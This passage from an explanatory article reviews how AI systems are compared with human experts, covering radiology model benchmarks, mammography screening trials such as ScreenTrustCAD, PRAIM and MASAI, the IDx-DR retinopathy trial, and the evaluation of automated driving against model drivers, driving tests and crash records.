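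The claim that Gemini outscored the trainees is less secure. The trainees' total of 45% is inconsistent with their scores by type of scan in the original study, which were 57%, 58% and 53%. Weighted by the number of cases, these average about 56%, and the breakdown by body system gives about 55%. If the breakdowns are right and the total is wrong, Gemini at best matched the trainees. The radiologists lead whichever figure is right.

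The second version of the test has 200 cases, and readers also rate their confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000, so each case is worth up to ten points. A model that answered every case with full confidence and got 120 right would earn 1,200 points and lose 800, for a score of 400. A model that answered only 120 cases, also with full confidence, and got 100 right would score 800, despite making fewer correct diagnoses.

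The radiologists scored 988.7 points. Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, was the best of 16 models with 758, or 77% of the radiologists' total. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, nearly matching the radiologists. Several models would have scored much better if they had indicated uncertainty more often. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer models since, so the current gap may be smaller.

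These results do not reliably show how quickly the models improved. Gemini 3 Pro was 26 points behind the radiologists on the first version and almost level with them on the second. The model appears to be the same in both, so most of that change probably came from differences between the two tests. The new cases may have been harder for people, the panel may have been weaker, or radiologists may have answered "I don't know" where they would previously have guessed correctly. The rise from 30% to 57% on identical cases is better evidence of progress.

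OwnYourAI's *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, a company's summary of a study, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3% on the Japanese specialist examination, while newly certified radiologists scored between 65% and 83%. A model can therefore pass the examination that qualifies radiologists and still trail them by 26 points on hard cases. Examination questions come with text, which can help a model that reads images poorly, although Gemini did better with the images than without them.

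*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared AI systems with board-certified radiologists and classed some systems as ignoring the X-ray. Three radiologists scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3% on a set of 80 difficult films. Every film in that set showed the finding in question, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The study also used a balanced set of 200 cases, where a system that ignored the image should score near 50%, and tested for equivalence with a margin of ten points either way.

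Models tested in 2026 still had weaknesses in reading images. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), models had an average diagnostic score of 0.65 in radiology, the lowest of the specialties listed, compared with 0.95 in neurology. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave seven leading systems 32 real cases, each chosen for a feature likely to mislead a reader who relies on familiar patterns. They report that the models stopped reading an image at the first finding. Radiologists also make this mistake, which they call "satisfaction of search". Only a test that gives models and radiologists the same cases could show which group makes it more often.

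## Medical imaging in practice

A test on stored scans measures how well a program reads images. In a clinic, the outcome also depends on how radiologists use its output and on whether the scanners and patients resemble those in the test. In the United States, for example, an earlier generation of mammography software did well in the laboratory and spread to most of the country before large studies of ordinary practice found no benefit.

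### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether they need further tests. The FDA approved CAD in 1998, but radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001 (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

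In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary practice. They examined 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during that period. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that with the software, radiologists called back 32% more women for further tests and 20% more women had a biopsy, with no clear gain in early detection. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to NEJM Clinician.

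Other studies were more favourable. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 American study in which CAD helped single readers find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women in England. Most had their mammograms read both by two readers and by one reader with CAD. The two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and the single reader with CAD found 198 but recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%).

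CAD's supporters could also argue that Fenton's radiologists were new to the software and mostly read film, which digital images were replacing. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
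| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Sensitivity, 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, the same 107 | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, the drop in sensitivity with CAD was statistically significant. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about that figure because it comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD on harder cases. The evidence that CAD did not help is much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

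The early laboratory studies had misled people because they counted how many cancers CAD marked on selected mammograms. CAD marked most of them, but it also marked a great many harmless spots. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. A radiologist who dismisses that many will probably also dismiss some correct marks, which the laboratory studies counted as successes.

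In another common design, a radiologist recorded a reading without CAD, then looked at the marks and recorded a second one. This shows which cancers radiologists find only after seeing the marks. It cannot show whether they search less carefully when they know they will see the marks, because they already know this during the first reading. There is some evidence that CAD affects how radiologists search. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to flag certain visible tumours if CAD had left them unmarked.

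By 2015, seventeen years after the FDA approved it, CAD cost Americans more than $400 million a year. The Hospitalist adapted Fenton's commentary on the new results under the headline *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

### IDx-DR and its fixed targets

CAD always left the decision to a radiologist. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that it allowed to diagnose a disease without a clinician interpreting the image. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, and reports whether a patient has more than a mild form.

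*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx's software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. Ordinary staff photographed the patients' eyes after four hours of training. For the reference standard, specialist photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three expert graders at a centre in Wisconsin decided by majority vote. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the program beforehand and kept the company away from the results.

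The trial had no human baseline. To succeed, the researchers had to show that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, each with 97.5% confidence. They had designed the trial around higher targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity.

| | Floor to rule out | Target | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

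The results passed both floors easily. Abràmoff and colleagues describe the software as exceeding the 85% target, but although the estimate is above 85%, part of its confidence interval is not. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the software finds more than 75% of cases, and weaker evidence that it finds more than 85%.

A fixed target avoids disputes over which doctors to test and under what conditions, and it doesn't change when doctors improve or lose skill. But meeting it does not establish parity with an eye doctor. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. The software compares well with those figures, but they come from other patients and vary too much to serve as a single human score.

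The target also needs justification, since a program that barely passed the floor would miss a quarter of cases. The best justification is that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. Suppose half of people with diabetes see a specialist who finds 90% of cases, and the rest see nobody. The specialists would find 45% of all cases, so a program that found 75% and reached everyone at their family doctor's office would do much better. But a patient who already sees the specialist every year would be worse off switching to the program.

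A sensitivity target means little unless the regulator also specifies the reference standard. An almost identical version of the software had scored 97% on a laboratory dataset, where experts set the correct answers from the same flat photographs the software saw. The better pictures used in the trial revealed disease that those photographs could not show. In a Dutch study of IDx-DR, sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review of such systems.

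The target covers only the detection of retinopathy. Eleven patients in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a negative result for retinopathy. The software does not test for glaucoma, so this was not an error, but an eye doctor might have noticed the sign. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the 819 patients they analysed may have had glaucoma and gone without a referral. In a comparison with a full eye examination, any missed glaucoma would have counted against the software.

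### Replacing one of two readers

The newer mammography software learns from large collections of images and makes far fewer false marks than CAD did. Three large European studies, each with a different design, tested it in working screening programmes that normally use double reading.

In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and a program from the company Lunit each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital without seeing one another's answers (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what would have happened with any combination of first readers.

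| First readers | Sent for discussion | Recalled | Cancers found | Ratio to two radiologists (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | – |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 1.08 (1.04 to 1.11) |

The outcome was the number of cancers found within three months of the mammogram, and the margin allowed a relative loss of 15%. The researchers chose that figure because the least sensitive quarter of radiologists in an earlier study were 15% less sensitive than the most sensitive quarter. The margin was generous, at about 37 of the 250 cancers, but the result did not depend on it because one radiologist with AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did. The hospital would also have needed half as many first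 readings.

The human baseline was also strong. All 11 of the hospital's breast radiologists took part, and their median experience was 17 years. The hospital began using AI in its routine screening in June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023). Lunit was one of the study's funders.

One large gap in the design is that the researchers cannot compare rates of interval cancer, because every woman had all three readings. If AI found a cancer that both radiologists missed, the woman was treated, so nobody can know whether the tumour would have caused symptoms before her next screening.

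### When radiologists choose whether to use AI

The German study PRAIM was much larger but did not assign anyone to a group. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use software from Vara. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the software. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

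The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's list. If the radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations normal, a "safety net" warning showed where to look again. This avoids much of the trouble with CAD, because the radiologist sees a warning only after deciding, and only for about one examination in 100. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these warnings, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer.

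The outcomes were cancers found and women recalled, with a relative margin of 10% for each. After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, well within the margin.

The adjustment matters a great deal because the control group had a disproportionate share of suspicious mammograms. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" with Vara's software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because Vara's lacked a useful zoom function. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this while they were still collecting data and had to replace their planned analysis. They gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall into either group, given the radiologists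 involved and the software's tag.

Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers detected and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, against 6.0 and 38.4 in the comparison group. The adjustment increased the gain in cancer detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The analysis is reasonable, and its results barely changed when the researchers varied it. They also tested it on a sham intervention, which should show no effect, and found an effect of 0.8%. But the interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so this check could not rule out a sizeable bias.

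More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct. Some cases would never become dangerous, and treating them does only harm. The rate of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, was not significant. Lehman's team had also found more DCIS with CAD. A higher detection rate is therefore hard to interpret until later results show whether fewer women develop advanced or interval cancers.

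### A randomised trial that counted interval cancers

The Swedish trial MASAI measured that later outcome. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on almost 106,000 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022 and were randomly assigned to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and radiologists read all of them. One radiologist read those that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, with the software's marks to help them.

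The main outcome was the interval cancer rate, with a relative margin of 20%. DenseBreast-info's *Hawaii and Utah Add Bills + MASAI Trial* gives the counts by group.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All known cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

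The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial passed, establishing that AI-supported reading is unlikely to raise the rate by more than about a fifth. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, but a difference that size could easily be chance, so DenseBreast-info overstates the result when it writes that AI "reduced interval cancer rates".

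The gain in sensitivity was significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. Most of the additional cancers that AI helped find therefore probably would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and those women gained from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused symptoms, and detecting them would raise the measured sensitivity without helping anyone.

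*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, is more hopeful. It treats the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more worrying than DCIS, so this result is more encouraging than PRAIM's. But the harmless cancers that screening detects are also small tumours that have not spread. The next screening round should help show whether the benefit is real, because it should find fewer dangerous cancers if AI is already catching them earlier.

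*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that radiologists recalled slightly more women with AI (2.2%) than without it (2.0%) in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. According to the expert panel, reading workload fell by 44%.

MASAI is the best evidence that a screening programme can drop the second reader for most women. The trial tested one AI system in one country, and its results apply less to the United States, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. An American clinic that copied MASAI would save no readings and would have to add a second reader for women with the highest AI risk scores.

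### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

All three studies support AI working with radiologists. The evidence for AI working without them is weaker, although Vara's software now has a European certificate to clear some mammograms by itself.

The most direct evidence is the "AI alone" row from ScreenTrustCAD. The software found 246 cancers to the two radiologists' 250, with 47% fewer recalls, and no radiologist would have looked at about 94% of the women's mammograms. But radiologists still discussed the flagged mammograms and decided whom to recall, and they knew whether their colleagues had flagged them too. In a real programme where AI did all the first readings, they would not have that information, and they might recall more healthy women or dismiss more cancers. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the information also biased the result against AI, because radiologists who knew that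 two colleagues had seen nothing may have dismissed some cancers that only AI had flagged.

Eisemann and colleagues simulated automatic clearing with the PRAIM data. They assumed nobody read the 56.7% of mammograms the software tagged "normal", and counted any cancers among them as missed. The AI group still had 16.7% more cancers detected and 15% fewer recalls than the control group. In the whole study, radiologists found only 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms with that tag, or about one in 5,800.

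That count leaves out any cancer that the radiologists also missed, and the tag may have made them miss more. In the AI group, where at least one reader could see the tag, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 "normal" examinations. In the control group they found 25 among 107,164, almost twice the rate. The numbers are small and the groups were not random, but radiologists also spent much less time on tagged examinations, a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for those without a tag or a warning. Interval cancers among the women with "normal" tags would be a better test, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years.

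Automatic clearing is also being studied for chest X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review, found that programs cleared an average of 42.3% of them without a radiologist, with a sensitivity of 97.8%, compared with 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists. The comparison gives the software an advantage, because a program that can pass every doubtful film to a person loses little by flagging too many, while a radiologist has to reach a diagnosis.

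*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, concludes that AI is well supported as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. When AI read alone, its average AUC was about 0.89, with a predicted range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. At 0.73, a program would rank a healthy woman as more suspicious than a woman with cancer about a quarter of the time. The review also says that no trial had yet reported interval-cancer results. MASAI has since reported them, but only for a system in which a radiologist read every mammogram, so the conclusion about replacement still holds.

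### Spotting a decline after release

Even a good trial tests only particular versions of a program on particular machines, and both change. During PRAIM, Vara updated its AI models three times and the product as a whole ten times. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one mammography program on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the highest score, 10, to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but it did no better on interval cancers. The newer version was better overall, but in a programme run like MASAI, where a score of 10 brings in a second radiologist, switching to it would also change which women's mammograms a second radiologist reads.

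The make of scanner also matters, according to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a study of 22,673 examinations on three makes. It included only 115 cancers found by screening, so the estimate for each make is imprecise. ScreenTrustCAD's researchers set their program's threshold using older images from two Stockholm hospitals. They aimed for a 2% gain in cancers found and got 4%, an error that favoured patients in this case. They wrote in 2023 that no quality-assurance protocols existed to detect and correct this kind of drift, and that hospitals might need to recalibrate the software repeatedly.

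Vara tries to fill that gap with a monitoring system that can stop automatic clearing at a site. TechRepublic reports that the company built it on more than seven years of data from clinics. Such a system can react quickly to some signals, such as the share of women the software clears. A typical PRAIM site screened about 24,000 women a year, or 2,000 a month. If the software normally clears 57% of them, chance will rarely move the monthly share by more than about two percentage points, so a faulty scanner that pushed it to 65% would stand out within weeks. Whether the additional women cleared have cancer cannot be determined from the share.

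The site could answer that question by counting the cancers it finds, but only slowly. It would find about 150 a year. If the software deteriorated and the site began to find 10% fewer, it would need about five years of data for an 80% chance of noticing, with a 2.5% risk of a false alarm, even if it knew its normal rate exactly. Having radiologists reread a random sample of the cleared mammograms would not help much either. At PRAIM's rate of one cancer in 5,800, a site that checked one cleared mammogram in 20 would find a missed cancer about once every eight or nine years.

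Pooling data from twelve such sites would reveal the same 10% fall in about five months, fast enough to catch a bad software update that affects them all. But data from the other eleven sites would dilute the effect of a problem with one site's scanner. Interval cancers take longer still, and someone has to link each diagnosis to the earlier mammogram. Because registries had been making those links for years, American researchers could show that CAD had failed.

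## Driving: comparison with a model driver

A regulator has to approve or reject a driverless vehicle before it has covered the hundreds of millions of miles needed to compare death rates. Regulators and developers therefore use two substitutes. The first is to compare the vehicle's responses to simulated emergencies with those of a model driver, a set of equations for how a careful person would react. The second is a driving test, in which examiners judge how the vehicle behaves on the road.

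### The model driver in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. A system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide what is preventable, the regulation uses the simulated performance of a competent and careful driver. As guidance, an annex offers two models of that driver for three emergencies: another car cuts in, the car in front moves aside to reveal an obstacle, or the car in front brakes hard.

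The first model handles a cut-in as follows:

1. It ignores the other car until the car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane, since drivers normally wander by about that much.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. It brakes only if the two cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared, and stays there. The model never steers.

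Suppose an automated car is travelling at 108 km/h and a car in the next lane at 72 km/h, so the gap shrinks by 10 metres per second. The slower car starts to cut in, and is 25 metres ahead when it drifts past the 0.375-metre limit. In the 1.15 seconds before the model driver brakes, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres, to 13.5. A collision is then 1.35 seconds away, so the model driver brakes. The gap shrinks by another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and the closing speed falls to 7.7 metres per second. Eliminating the remaining closing speed takes 7.7² / (2 × 7.6), or 3.9 metres. The gap shrinks by 21 metres in total, so the model driver avoids the crash with four metres to spare, and the automated system is expected to avoid it too.

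If the gap had been 18 metres, the model driver would have hit the other car at a closing speed of 24 km/h, and the crash would have counted as unpreventable. Even then, the regulation would still require the system to avoid the collision if it could do so safely.

### How the choice of model changes the verdict

The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, can brake gently before a situation becomes an emergency. As soon as the other car moves towards its lane, the model checks whether the two cars' paths are likely to cross. It then waits 0.75 seconds and brakes in proportion to the risk, at up to 4 metres per second squared as a precaution and up to 6 if a collision looks close.

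The main text of the regulation also contains a binding rule for cut-ins that uses neither model. Like the EU's rule for driverless vehicles, it requires the system to avoid the crash if the time to collision is longer than a set limit, in this case

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The clock starts when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and the EU rule's condition of 0.72 seconds' visibility applies here too. At 10 metres per second the limit is 1.18 seconds.

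The table applies all three to the same cut-in. It assumes that the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the cars are 1.8 metres wide, and the slower car moves sideways from the middle of its lane at a steady one metre per second.

| Gap at the 0.375-metre limit | First model | Second model | Does the binding rule require avoidance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 metres | Avoids the crash | Avoids the crash | Yes |
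| 20 metres | Hits at 14 km/h | Avoids the crash | Yes |
| 18 metres | Hits at 24 km/h | Avoids the crash | No |

The second model has weaker brakes but starts braking almost 0.8 seconds earlier, which is enough to avoid all three crashes. If a system crashed at 18 metres, its manufacturer could cite the first model to argue that the crash was unpreventable, while a critic could cite the second to argue that it was preventable. The annex says guidance "can be taken" from both models and does not rank them.

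Researchers at the European Commission proposed the second model in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). They compared it with the two models then in the regulation and one from industry, all of which either did nothing or braked fully. They found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable cases and that their model best matched real traffic. But that traffic was everyday motorway driving, which contains few emergencies.

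*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from an American study that had put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars. In each, another car cut in and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event in a simulator, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model respond instead.

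The first model braked later than the volunteer in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked at all, typically by half a second, and it crashed in three. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, so the "competent and careful" driver failed to prevent an eighth of them, though the sample is small and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32%. The comparison also favours the volunteers, because the researchers selected events in which the volunteers had not crashed. This probably makes little difference, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes. Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues thought the group was probably no safer than average, so a careful driver should have done better than they did.

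All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. People react faster when a threat develops faster, but the first model always takes 1.15 seconds to react. A system that only matched that model could therefore pass the comparison and still crash where ordinary drivers would not.

The second model had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the volunteers in 28 of the 38 events, in five of them by more than two seconds. Once it braked for a car two lanes away. A model that brakes whenever a nearby car wobbles will already have slowed down before a real cut-in, so it may classify a crash as preventable when no careful person could have prevented it. That makes the second model the safer choice for a regulator, but it does not accurately represent a careful human either.

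### Waymo's attentive driver

The American robotaxi company Waymo built its own model driver, NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". NIEON's reaction time depends on the situation. Waymo's researchers estimated it from recordings of crashes and near-crashes in which people were watching the road, by measuring how quickly evidence built up that another road user was doing something unexpected. Once it reacts, NIEON can brake at up to 8.3 metres per second squared and can also swerve.

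The model is better than any real driver in two respects. It never looks away, even to check a mirror or adjust the heating, as every real driver sometimes does. The simulation also tries braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and keeps the best result. A real driver has to choose without knowing how each will turn out. The Department for Transport says that an ideal driver of this kind may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions".

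*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares NIEON with Waymo's system in simulated crashes drawn from the 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a taxi service. An outside engineering firm, which did not know who the client was or how the results would be used, reconstructed the crashes that had adequate records. Waymo then replaced one of the original drivers with its system in each simulation. It excluded heavy trucks, faster roads and other cases its taxis could not have met, which left 91 drivers' roles.

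In 52 of those roles, the original driver had created the danger, for example by running a red light. Waymo's system avoided all 52 crashes by not doing what the driver had done. In the other 39, the driver had to respond to someone else's mistake. Waymo's system avoided 20 of those crashes without an emergency manoeuvre, and in three more another vehicle hit it from behind. The comparison with NIEON covered the remaining 16.

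| 16 emergencies | NIEON | Waymo's system |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 10 (62.5%) | 12 (75%) |
| Reduction in risk of serious injury | 84% | 93% |

Waymo's system avoided only two more crashes than NIEON. If each were equally likely to do better in either of those two crashes, the same one would do better in both half the time by chance. The injury estimates are stronger evidence, because Waymo's system had a lower injury risk than NIEON in all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid. In all six, a vehicle turned left across NIEON's path, and in three of them NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

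A more serious limitation is that NIEON takes over from Waymo's system only once an emergency has begun, so it starts at whatever speed and position Waymo's system had chosen. The comparison therefore tests how well each responds to an emergency, but not whether a careful person would have got into it. In one of the 16 cases, NIEON's injury risk was higher than in the original fatal crash. The original driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while NIEON started at Waymo's slightly higher speed.

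Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They used one reconstruction of each crash although the records were consistent with several, mostly left out surrounding traffic, and did not simulate component failures. People also caused all of the crashes, so the crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

### When the developer runs the simulation

Waymo designed the model driver (NIEON), the vehicle software and the simulator, and its own employees ran the comparison. The company also uses NIEON to decide whether new software is ready to drive without a person. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), the software must do at least as well as NIEON across groups of similar emergencies, such as those involving cyclists, but not in every emergency. Waymo does not weight the emergencies by how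 often they happen, so a pass does not predict a crash rate.

Waymo checks the simulator against reality before each new driverless launch by staging about 70 of the simulated emergencies on a test track with the same software. The simulator passes if it shows at least as many collisions as the track tests. It also runs each part of the software slowly, at a speed that part beats 95% of the time. These sensible precautions make the simulated system look worse rather than better. However, the track tests use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, because hitting a real car would be dangerous. The tests are therefore weaker evidence about emergencies with left-turning cars, the only kind of the 16 Chandler emergencies in which Waymo's system crashed.

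An independent body could greatly reduce the remaining doubts by choosing the emergencies itself and keeping them secret until the test. It would also have to approve the model driver, since a model that reacts more slowly would make any system look better.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows why the starting speed matters. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old crossing the road in a school zone, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. Waymo wrote in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the child ran out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit the child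 at about 14 mph.

If the model is right, the car's faster reaction made the impact much less severe. But a person who had slowed to 10 mph because of the school would have hit the child at no more than 10 mph, even without braking. A crossing guard and several double-parked cars were nearby, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), and federal investigators are examining whether the car was cautious enough. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, pointed out in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than older ones but much worse safety records.

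### A driving test for machines

An examiner in the car could have judged whether 17 mph was too fast for that street. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the country's driving tests, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its framework for assessing driving examiners into a set of skills for automated vehicles. The Department for Transport intends to use this skill set first for companies that want to run commercial pilots, and expects it to help decide later whether a vehicle passes the legal self-driving test.

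RDW, the Dutch authority that bases its standard on admission to examiner training, is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, which would compare a system with that standard in several categories of driving. Both authorities' standards are well above that of a new driver, so they fit the legal wording better than the ordinary test would. Neither approach produces a number like the 21 metres in the cut-in example, so two examiners could disagree about the same drive.

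The Department assumes that good behaviour will lead to equal safety, but it cites no study of whether automated vehicles that do well in such assessments later have fewer crashes.

In one respect, a driving test should predict a machine's later driving better than a person's. A human candidate may drive carefully for the examiner and then speed, drink or use a phone when alone. Software does not get tired or drunk, and it should drive the same way the next day unless its developer has tuned it to the test.

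A driving test is less reliable evidence of skills it doesn't cover, especially when it is used to assess software. An examiner who watches a person handle junctions and pedestrians well can reasonably assume that the person will also recognise an unusual vehicle or a police officer's hand signal, because people learn these things together. But software can drive very well through a city and still fail at one uncommon task.

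Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo recalled the software, but The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents known to the federal road-safety agency (NHTSA) happened after the date by which Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, and later incidents may partly reflect a larger fleet or closer scrutiny.

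An ordinary test drive could easily miss such a fault. Suppose a system illegally passes one stopped school bus in 100. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten staged encounters without doing so. If 2,895 cars with that system each met one stopped bus a day, they would illegally pass about 29 buses every day. One human driver with the same fault, also meeting one stopped bus each school day, would illegally pass about two in a school year.

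Examiners can compensate by making a machine's test far longer than a person's. They could run thousands of simulated encounters, repeat the rare ones on a track and vary them so that the developer cannot prepare for a fixed route. They would also need to repeat the test after major software updates, whereas a person can drive for decades after passing once.

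## Driving: crash records

A crash record does not depend on a model driver or an examiner's opinion, but a company needs years of driving on public roads to build one. Waymo is the only operator that has published enough driverless mileage for a detailed comparison with people. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. They crashed far less often than human drivers, though the size of the difference depends on several adjustments to the figures.

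### Making the rates comparable

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, and it can be misleading if crashes are confused with crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's record includes every crash that involved one of its vehicles, so the fair comparison is with the 3.3. Comparing it with the 1.9 would make the fleet look almost 80% worse.

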